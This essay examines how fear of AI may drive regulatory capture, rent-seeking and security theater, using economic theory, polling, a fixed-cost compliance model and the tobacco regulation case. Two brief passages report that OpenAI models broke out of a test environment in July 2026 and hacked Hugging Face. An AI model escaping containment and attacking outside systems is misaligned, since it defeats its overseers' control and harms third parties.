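# How Fear of AI Is Used to Capture Regulation and Sell False Security

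## Capture, rent-seeking and security theater: the basic ideas

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on artificial intelligence, wrote on X that the AI company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also said it was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

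People who warn of a danger can gain from the warning. A firm may win rules that hurt its rivals, a vendor may sell protection that does not work, and a lobby may use one fear to defeat rules that another fear prompted. Economists have studied such gains since the 1960s, mostly in industries like trucking, oil and air travel, and people now use their terms, often loosely, in arguments about AI. Those who accuse others of seeking these gains can face the same accusation. Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official, and venture capitalists usually do better when the startups they fund have fewer rules to follow.

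### Rent and rent-seeking

In economics, rent is income above what a competitive market would pay. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Gordon Tullock* gives the textbook measure, which is what producers receive minus the least they would have accepted. If a laboratory would test a product for $80, and a rule that shuts out other laboratories lets it charge $100, the rent is $20. A firm can also earn a rent by making something better than anyone else can, and few people object to that, but the rents discussed here come from a rule or a fear.

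Rent-seeking means spending effort or money to obtain rents, for example by lobbying for a rule that keeps rivals out. The economist Gordon Tullock explained in 1967 why it matters, and Anne Krueger named it in 1974. Before Tullock's work, economists measured a monopoly's harm to society only by the purchases that its high price deterred. They didn't count the extra money from customers who kept buying, because it was a transfer from those customers to the monopolist. Measured this way, the harm looked tiny. Econlib cites an estimate of about 0.1 percent of gross national product for the United States in the 1950s.

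Tullock objected that people spend real resources to get hold of a transfer, as burglars spend on tools and householders on locks. Tollison (2012) argues in *The economic theory of rent seeking* that this spending turns a transfer into a social cost. Suppose a license is worth $10 million and ten firms have an equal chance at it. Each can rationally spend up to $1 million on lobbyists. If all ten spend that much, their combined spending equals the full value of the license.

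### Who gets the rules: Stigler and the public interest view

The standard account of which groups obtain such rents is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which starts from the state's power to coerce, a power companies lack. An industry can seek four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, policies that hold back substitutes or promote complements (butter makers want less margarine and more bread), and fixed prices. A barrier to entry usually serves an industry better than cash, because a subsidy attracts new rivals who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota system for imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, although about $2.5 billion in cash would have benefited the industry just as much.

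A democracy puts up with that partly because each person loses so little. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion comes to $25 each, and few people would study petroleum policy, let alone organize a campaign, to save $25 a year. The oil companies, however, gain far more from the policy than they spend on lobbyists and campaign contributions. A politician who refuses favors to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and gets little thanks from a public that never noticed. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of Stigler's argument to Mancur Olson, who had argued that compact groups organize better than large, scattered ones. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit."

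The firms that benefit from regulation aren't always the biggest. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. He compared the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroad hauls were longer, so that trucks threatened the railroads less. The last pattern looks like railroad influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation. States with long hauls may have fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endanger fewer of them. Stigler also tested whether occupations with more political strength won licensing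 laws earlier, and conceded that those results were "not robust."

Stigler wanted to displace the public interest theory, which holds that governments regulate to protect people where markets fail. Markets can fail when a factory's smoke drifts over neighbors who never bought its goods, or when buyers cannot tell a safe drug from a dangerous one. The public interest theory explains some later events better than Stigler's does. Governments adopted consumer and environmental rules that industry fought hard. Then, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing barriers that Stigler's theory predicted incumbents would defend.

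The same rule can also fit both theories. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's model, cited two examples: the requirement that drug makers prove their products safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both may protect the public on balance, but they also impose fixed costs that large firms can bear more easily than small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that many smaller banks left the business after Dodd-Frank.

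### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation, or of its absence, to serve a special interest at the public's expense. The accusation is cheap to make, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to raise its price. They ask three things of anyone who alleges it:

- an account of the public interest specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
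- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- evidence that the industry intended the shift, worked for it, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry profits from a rule is far from enough by this standard. Every rule redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this problem with a warning from the economist Roger Noll.

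Capture also comes in degrees. *Conclusion*, by Moss and Carpenter, sets out a test that can be simplified to B − K − C, where B is a rule's benefits, K is its costs and C is the value that capture destroys. Capture is weak if the result is above zero and strong if it is below. Suppose a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 6. If capture destroys 2, the public still gains 2, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If capture destroys 5, the public loses 1, and repealing or replacing the rule makes more sense. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, but they are judging from the case studies in their volume and don't provide a count.

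They also think the usual aim of capture has changed. Firms today probably press more often to weaken or remove rules ("corrosive capture," in Moss and Carpenter's term) than to build barriers against newcomers. So a campaign against regulation can itself be an attempt at capture, even one that uses a warning against capture as its slogan.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory doesn't explain why people with nothing to gain campaign for a rule that mainly enriches an industry. Bruce Yandle came to the question by noticing that industries sometimes support costly rules. He joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, ready to teach regulators some economics, and discovered that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of such rules.

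Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because they removed legal competition for one day a week. Regulators were content too, since a closing rule is easy to administer.

Each group gives the other something it lacks. The Baptists supply a respectable reason to vote for the law and then monitor its enforcement, which bootleggers can't easily do themselves. The bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. The two groups need not conspire or even meet. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written 16 years later, adds that their interests differ on the details. Bootleggers want legal shops closed on Sundays but don't want people to drink less that day, so they would not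 support a restriction on Sunday drinking itself, although Baptists might. The details of a proposal are therefore a better guide to who stands to profit than its stated purpose.

The "bootleggers and Baptists" label describes who backs a rule and why, not whether the rule is good. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, earned $86.6 million in a single quarter, up 81 percent from the year before. Those profits are no evidence either way about whether the owl needed the forest. Yandle remarked that once people know the theory, they start to see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere, so an apparent case needs further investigation.

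R Street, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, has applied the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large incumbent developers as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are undoubtedly sincere, and argues that AI safety laws invite capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks." That is fair, but R Street also suggests that private arrangements may be preferable to public rules, and that judgment depends heavily on the size of the risks. A somewhat captured rule could be well worth having if it guards against a catastrophe, but not if it guards against a trivial harm.

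### Security theater

People use fear to sell products and procedures as well as laws. The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" in 2003. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) applies it to measures that make people feel more secure without making them more secure. One example is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001 with no bullets in their guns. Another is the guard in an office lobby who checks that each visitor has a photo ID, which terrorists can have too.

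Schneier defends some security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that fitted newborns with electronic ankle bracelets, which set off an alarm if a baby left the maternity ward. About 233 infant abductions had occurred in the United States in 22 years, roughly one for every 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. The bracelets did little about the dangers that babies really faced, but they were cheap and they calmed parents whose fear far exceeded the risk, so Schneier thought them reasonable. Security theater becomes a problem when people feel safer than they are, or when it takes money from something that works. This can happen without anyone lying, which distinguishes most security theater from the sale of fake security devices.

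A measure that is theater against one threat can still be useful against another. Schneier observes that the bracelets gave the hospital real protection against lawsuits, since abduction statistics might not persuade a jury. A company that buys AI safety products could likewise get a certificate that helps it in court without making the public any safer.

### Three outcomes and three questions

People can exploit the fear of AI to win a rule that favors them, to sell a product that does not protect, or to block or weaken a rule. Each outcome harms different people. A rule that favors its sponsor harms competitors and their customers. A useless product harms the buyer, who may never find out, and anyone who relied on it. When a lobby defeats a good rule, often by raising some other fear such as lost jobs or a foreign rival's lead, it harms the people the rule would have protected. Fixing one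 of these problems can cause another. Repealing a safety law because it favors incumbents may give an opposing lobby what it wants, and a law that requires every developer to buy an audit creates customers for worthless audits.

People arguing over these cases also tend to mix up three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the advocate is sincere, and whether the proposal serves the public. In his sentence, Sacks used "fear-mongering" to dispute the danger, the honesty of the warning, or both, and "regulatory capture" to dispute the proposal. Each question needs its own evidence. Technical work helps answer the first, and the advocate's conduct helps answer the second, especially when honesty works against the advocate's interests. Answering the third requires comparing the proposal with its alternatives, including doing nothing.

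The answers differed in 1977, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require scrubbers, costly equipment that removes sulfur from smoke, in every newly built coal-fired power plant, even those burning low-sulfur coal. The danger was real, since sulfur dioxide damages the lungs. The environmental groups that welcomed the law had no evident reason to fake their concern. Producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern states also welcomed it, because it removed much of the advantage of cleaner coal from the West. But the rule served the public worse than a plain limit on emissions could have, since some plants would have met such a limit more cheaply by changing their coal. Yandle counts western miners and electricity customers among the losers, along with, in some cases, people who wanted clean air.

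## How warnings create demand for rules and products

Eastern coal producers would have had little hope of a rule that favored their coal without the public's worry about dirty air, which they did not create. Such worry tends to lead to a rule or a sale in stages. Something vivid happens, people keep talking about it, the public becomes concerned, officials feel they have to act, and somebody offers a proposal or product that was ready beforehand. People who hope to profit can push this process along at any stage, as can people who are simply right about the danger.

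### How a belief spreads

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of the early steps. They start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. When people talk about an example, others recall it more easily, so the danger seems more plausible and people talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this cycle an availability cascade, and they think two kinds of social influence drive it.

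One is informational, in that people who know little about a danger rely on the opinions of others, which is usually sensible. Suppose that a hundred people each have one weak clue about whether a chemical is harmful, and they give their opinions in turn. The first two have clues that point to harm, so they say "harmful." The third has a clue that points the other way, but reasons that two clues outweigh one and also says "harmful." The fourth hears three matching opinions, although only the first two reflect the speakers' own clues, and may agree for the same reason as the third. The remaining 96 can all do the same, and the group may be wrong even though everyone was honest and reasoned sensibly.

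The other influence is reputational. People say what wins approval and avoid saying what brings criticism, whatever they privately believe. A senator who doubts that the chemical is harmful may vote to ban it anyway, because a vote against the ban looks like indifference to sick children. Other doubters then hear less doubt expressed, which also strengthens the informational cascade. Better information may not help much, since the senator already has it. Kuran and Sunstein therefore proposed both creating a public database of scientific findings about risks and better insulating civil servants from mass demands for new rules.

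Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to set off cascades on purpose. Companies that want limits on lawsuits publicize a few enormous damages awards, and environmental groups that want tighter rules publicize Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. The motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. Kuran and Sunstein say such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to long-neglected problems, and sometimes do great harm.

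The theory appeals to people who think others' fears are overblown. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI startups, calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. In *Availability Cascades*, he introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with hobgoblins, most of them imaginary. But the theory also applies to fears of regulation. The belief that a safety law will destroy startups or give China the lead can spread in the same way.

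When officials feel pressure to act, they may have little time to compare options, which helps whoever has already drafted a rule. R Street worries that fears about AI will become "dominant heuristics" for lawmakers and voters and narrow the range of rules they consider.

### Cyber doom, before and after 2011

Computer security went through most of these steps in the late 2000s. In 2008 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, convened a commission to advise the next president. Two members of Congress chaired it. Its other members included security consultants and representatives of the information technology industry, some of whom could expect more business if the government took the commission's advice. That December the commission said America was losing a battle to protect cyberspace and recommended that the federal government regulate cyberspace. According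 to a trade publication, the commission's report became the basis for President Obama's review of cyber policy and for important bills in Congress.

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, called this threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that generally favors free markets. They mainly objected that the commission gave the public little it could check. For example, the commission reported that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins replied that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see if it is unlocked. Any beginner can do it, and the number of probes doesn't show how many break-ins succeeded.

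They compared the campaign to the case for invading Iraq in 2003, where the inflation of the threat is much better documented. Officials spoke of "weapons of mass destruction," a phrase that grouped nuclear weapons, which Iraq was unlikely to have, with chemical and biological weapons, which it was more likely to have but which are far less destructive. Officials also told reporters at *The New York Times* anonymously that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper's story on television. Viewers could easily have mistaken one source for two, like the fourth person in the chemical example.

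Brito and Watkins also warned of a "cyber-industrial complex" that would sell protection to the government and create demand for it. They still described the risks from criminals and hostile states as "no doubt real and pressing." Experts disagreed about the argument at the time. Schneier (2011), in *The Cyberwar Arms Race*, recommended it as a good paper, while *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), rejected its conclusions.

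Later events supported the skepticism only in part. In December 2015 hackers cut off the electricity of more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast to shut it down for days. Readers of Brito and Watkins who expected cyberattacks to remain a nuisance were wrong. But one senator had told a hearing in 2010 that the effects of cyberattacks could approach those of weapons of mass destruction, and none of these attacks came close. The commission seems to have been right that the danger was serious but to have argued for it badly, since the later damage does not make a count of probes good evidence.

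### What Americans say they fear

Many Americans are already concerned about AI, though how many depends on the question. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and found 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reads this as 73 percent believing there is a risk to humanity's survival. That reading is reasonable, but "could potentially" covers remote possibilities, and someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might well be somewhat concerned.

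Fewer people agree when a poll uses stronger wording. In a YouGov question that did not single out AI, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the samples also differ. YouGov, for instance, surveys volunteers, a method that Roser thinks can produce badly biased results. Still, advocates can find a real poll to cite whether they want a high number or a low one.

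Questions about the pace of AI give steadier results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 64 percent said "too fast," 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow," according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Seventy-six percent of Democrats said "too fast," compared with 54 percent of Republicans. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had included "not sure" as an answer, which 16 percent chose, but 63 percent still said "too quickly."

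Between those two polls, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The share who think AI is moving too fast was about the same after the incident as before, although such a vivid event might have started a cascade. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good also hardly changed, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent in September. These questions are broad, so fear of AI agents in particular may have grown without affecting the answers.

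Over a longer period, from 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The rise among liberals could be what Kuran and Sunstein call a "local" cascade, which stays within one group. It could also be a reaction to a Republican president who opposes slowing AI down, or liberals may have paid more attention to the evidence. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

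Widespread concern does not automatically put pressure on officials. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters in the poll thought AI could drive humanity extinct but did not name it. Politicians can usually ignore a worry that decides so few votes. If they do act, a public that isn't following closely leaves the details to those who are, often people with money at stake, as Stigler argued.

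The details matter because the public's demands are general. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans support requiring AI companies to meet "independent safety standards," even if that slows development, and 9 percent oppose it. The question doesn't specify who would write the standards or check them. A licensing agency, an industry-funded regulator and a firm that sells audits could each claim to be what that 86 percent wants.

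### What risk messages change

Polls alone can't show that warnings cause concern, because people who are already worried may pay more attention to warnings. Randomized experiments avoid this problem. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real stories, and ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

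The headlines about existential risk modestly raised concern about existential risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, they increased participants' rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the participants moving up one step and the rest not moving. The third experiment also used a 1-to-10 scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

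Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, which suits the companies responsible. They found no consistent evidence of this distraction. In the second experiment, which gave the complaint its strongest support, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, just short of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they raised it by 0.11 points, which was not significant. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Quinnipiac's respondents had similar priorities two years later: 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

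These experiments only partly address the question of who profits from fear. Participants saw one batch of headlines and answered in private, without the repetition or social pressure that a cascade needs. The second experiment also asked about support for AI policies, but the main article focuses on distraction and doesn't report the answers, so it gives no estimate of how far a warning moves people from concern to support for a rule. With 86 percent already in favor of safety standards, general support may not have much room to grow. Warnings could matter more by turning AI into an issue that people vote on, or by making one rule look like the obvious response.

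### Danger as advertising

Critics of AI companies suspect that warnings also help the companies sell the AI they warn about. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also implies that the model is very powerful, and investors and customers may focus mainly on the power.

The usual early example is GPT-2, a text-generating model, feeble by today's standards, that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had no commercial product to advertise at the time, and withholding the model lost it some goodwill among researchers, who expected to be able to check each other's work. But it did need money, and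 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July 2019. The publicity may have been valuable, though that doesn't show that OpenAI held back the full model to get it.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to selected organizations, citing the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Holding a model back loses sales, but it also makes access look valuable to desirable customers such as banks, software companies and governments. A company with a truly dangerous model and a company that wanted attention might both do this, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of either danger or publicity-seeking. Anthropic's claims about the model are more useful evidence because outsiders can test them. If a company reports that its model has found a serious flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can check whether the flaw exists. Nobody could have checked OpenAI's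 2019 worry about a flood of machine-written propaganda so directly at the time.

A more specific charge is that companies time alarming studies to coincide with product launches. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities shortly before release and often publish the results at launch, so the timing proves little. Better evidence would be that a company held back a finished study until it had something to sell, or publicized a frightening result and left out the tests in which the model failed to show the dangerous ability.

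The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to explain as advertising. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterward, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also tightened the test environments meant to keep models off the internet and expanded its monitoring of their reasoning. It attributed these measures partly to another model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in but posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's own rules. Such delays are expensive for a company racing its competitors, and the victim was another firm. The incident supports earlier warnings that AI models might escape a test environment and attack real systems. It is much weaker evidence for warnings about extinction, which depend on many further steps.

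Some of the AI industry's investors think that fear is bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts, for feeding the public's dislike of AI. Kahn notes that this dislike has contributed to opposition to the data centers that AI companies depend on. On the same podcast Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. The two complaints could both be true if fear impresses large customers and regulators but alienates people who live near proposed data centers. Anyone who thinks that alarm is simply good marketing also has to account for that opposition.

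Amodei replied that warnings from him and other AI leaders are not the main cause of the public's hostility, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust." He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is some support for his claim in polling. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so they are less likely to have gotten their fears mainly from those leaders.

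Opposition to data centers also seems to have more ordinary causes. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, reported by Texas Scorecard (2026), 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. The reasons people gave included electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. People who withdraw their support over $5 a month are probably not thinking about human extinction. General hostility to AI may make people readier to object, but judging by these figures, warnings about catastrophe account for only part of the local opposition to data centers, and perhaps a small part.

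### When a warning was inflated

To show that a warning was inflated, one has to compare it with the evidence that existed at the time. Judging it by what happened next is often unfair. If someone gives a disaster a 10 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, or the warning may have led people to prevent the disaster. And a bad argument, such as the count of probes, is still bad if the disaster later happens.

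The strongest proof that a threat was inflated is a conflict between what people said in public and what their own experts had told them. Before the Iraq war, the CIA had investigated the claim that Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger and concluded that it was false. Specialists at the Department of Energy had concluded that the aluminum tubes were unsuitable for enriching uranium. Officials used both claims anyway. For an AI company, the equivalent would be internal test results showing that a model could not do what the company was warning about. Outsiders rarely see such results unless an employee leaks them or a court or regulator demands them, so this kind of inflation could go undetected for years.

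Outsiders without internal documents can still check how well the public evidence supports the claim. They can ask whether a number measures the danger or only something related to it, and whether several reports trace back to a single source. They can also check whether one alarming term covers very different things. "AI risk" can mean a biased hiring tool or the end of humanity, and an advocate who proves the first and then asks for powers suited to the second is using the term the way the officials used "weapons of mass destruction".

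A record of specific forecasts also helps. Someone who gives each of 20 events a 10 percent chance should see about two of them happen. If none do, and the same person has made many such forecasts with the same result, inflated estimates become a good explanation. A warning that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity, with no date or probability, can't be tested this way, so it can't count as evidence of its author's accuracy.

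## Why a firm might ask to be regulated

Most companies complain about the cost of regulation, but economists explain that a company might ask for more of it if complying would cost its competitors even more. The company's profit depends on the rule that follows its warning about AI, so it can profit from an accurate warning as easily as from an inflated one.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a short paper on antitrust law, worked out this idea. Antitrust lawyers already knew about predatory pricing, in which a large company cuts its prices until its rivals give up and then raises them again. This is risky because the large company loses money faster than its smaller rivals do and may never earn it back. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require that early loss. Rivals with higher costs soon produce less, so the company can charge more or sell more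 right away, even if every rival stays in business.

A company can do this privately, for instance by persuading suppliers not to deal with a rival. Salop and Scheffman also mention an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labor, than for large ones, which relied on machinery. Government rules can have the same effect. A compulsory product standard may cost a large firm almost nothing and still shut out its rivals.

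The large firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit the large firm makes and $4 to each unit its rivals make, and the market price rises by $3. The large firm earns $2 more per unit, and the rivals earn $1 less. The strategy works best when customers have few alternatives. If they would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price can't rise, and the large firm earns $1 less per unit.

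Salop and Scheffman's theory is also consistent with a more innocent motive. A rule can make customers want a product more, and they may then be better off even at a higher price. A company might ask for safety rules because buyers would then trust its products, and its rivals could benefit from that trust too.

### Who pays decides who gains

Many compliance costs don't depend on how much a firm sells. An AI developer that has to write a safety plan and hire an auditor may pay about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, point out that the traditional theory dealt mainly with costs that rise with output. Fixed costs deserve separate treatment because they limit how many firms a market can support.

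In a standard model called Cournot competition with free entry, identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make based on how much the others make. When there are more firms, each sells less and the price falls, so each earns less. New firms keep entering as long as they can cover their fixed costs.

In the simplest version, the price falls in a straight line as total output grows. Each of n firms then sells an amount proportional to 1/(n+1), at a profit margin also proportional to 1/(n+1). Multiplying the two gives each firm earnings of V/(n+1)² before fixed costs, where V is the size of the market.

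Suppose V is $3,600 million a year and each firm has fixed costs of $22 million. With 11 firms, each earns $3,600 million divided by 144, or $25 million, and nets $3 million. A twelfth firm would cut each firm's earnings to about $21.3 million, which is less than the fixed costs, so it stays out.

Now suppose the government adopts a safety rule that raises each firm's fixed costs by $30 million a year, to $52 million. Eleven firms earning $25 million each can't cover that, so firms leave until seven remain. Each of the seven earns $56.25 million before fixed costs and $4.25 million after.

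The survivors' slight gain is a poor reason for a firm to lobby for the rule. A firm with no special advantage has a 7 in 11 chance of surviving, so it can expect about $2.7 million, less than the $3 million it started with. The gain also comes partly from rounding, since a market can't hold seven and a half firms. A rule that cost $34 million would also leave seven firms, but each would net only $0.25 million.

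If a firm already employs most of the people the rule requires and has to spend only $5 million more, its fixed costs come to $27 million and its profit to $29.25 million, almost ten times what it made before. Four competitors have left the market, and any newcomer would have to pay the full $52 million. Most of the firm's profit is now economic rent created by the rule.

With seven firms instead of 11, the gap between the price and the cost of making a unit grows by half, and customers lose about $134 million a year. If all seven firms pay the full cost, the industry's total profit also falls by about $3 million. The rule is still worth having if it prevents more than about $138 million of harm a year.

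Suppose instead that only the three largest firms have to pay the $30 million. The firms in the model are identical, so any three can stand in for the largest. The others still have fixed costs of $22 million each, so the market still supports 11 firms, and each still earns $25 million before fixed costs. The three firms that pay each lose $27 million a year. In the model, they would eventually leave and exempt firms would replace them. Real market leaders often have larger profits and could afford to stay, but they would have good reason to oppose the rule. A safety requirement can therefore help or hurt a large firm, depending on which other firms have to meet it.

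Exempting small firms, as several state AI laws do, only partly solves the problem, because a challenger about to outgrow the exemption still faces the cost of compliance. If growing past the threshold would earn such a firm an extra $20 million a year, but compliance would cost it $30 million, it will stay small or sell itself to a larger company. A market leader that already has the necessary staff might therefore support the rule, since the firms just below the threshold are often its most threatening competitors.

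The model compares a rule with no rule at all, but a firm may expect some kind of rule whatever it does. A large firm confident of surviving would prefer a rule for everyone, which leaves it with $4.25 million, to a rule for the three largest firms, which costs it $27 million. It might therefore campaign for the broader rule even if it didn't want to be regulated. Few cases provide evidence both of what the firm wanted, which is needed to tell such motives apart, and of what the rule did to its rivals, which is needed to tell whether the firm got its way.

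### Cigarettes: strong evidence of intent

In 1997 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and other tobacco companies went to court to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes. The Supreme Court ruled for them in 2000, holding that Congress had never given the agency that power. By then Philip Morris had decided to pursue FDA regulation, a decision that *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) dates to February 2000. In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Philip Morris supported and its main rivals opposed.

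The law suited a market leader. Philip Morris sold 50.4 percent of American cigarettes at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009), an opinion column critical of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* explains that a new product needed FDA approval unless it was substantially equivalent to, or a minor modification of, one already on sale. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) notes that products on the market by February 15, 2007 were exempt from this review. The law also restricted advertising, which Marlboro needed less than the smaller brands trying to win over its smokers.

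Philip Morris's competitor R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, had argued years earlier that FDA regulation would stop it from gaining market share, according to Convenience Store News' *R.J. Reynolds Lobbies Against Tobacco Bill*. Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." After the bill became law, Reynolds and Lorillard sued to overturn parts of it, and Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, did not join the case (Claims Journal's *Reynolds, Others Sue to Stop Parts of U.S. Tobacco Law* (2009)).

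Philip Morris's own documents, which became public through lawsuits, leave little doubt that it set out to shape the law. Barker describes how its representatives met with congressional staff and helped write legislation. The company criticized two early bills in public while rallying support for them in private, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress.

The documents are less clear about whether Philip Morris wanted to hurt its rivals. In 1998 a company lawyer, Mark Berlind, wrote a discussion paper that recommended seeking regulation. PR Watch's *What Philip Morris Seeks in FDA Regulation* quotes his worry that the FDA's usual standard, which requires it to ban drugs that are not safe and effective, "could ultimately lead to a new Prohibition." Berlind wanted a law that left adults free to take the risks of smoking. The company also insisted on protection from damages under state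 law, and it hoped to look respectable.

UCSF (2005) reported that Philip Morris's market research found 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. Such reassurance could raise demand without making cigarettes safer. The theory that Philip Morris wanted regulation to stop its rivals from gaining market share comes more from market analysts than from the documents.

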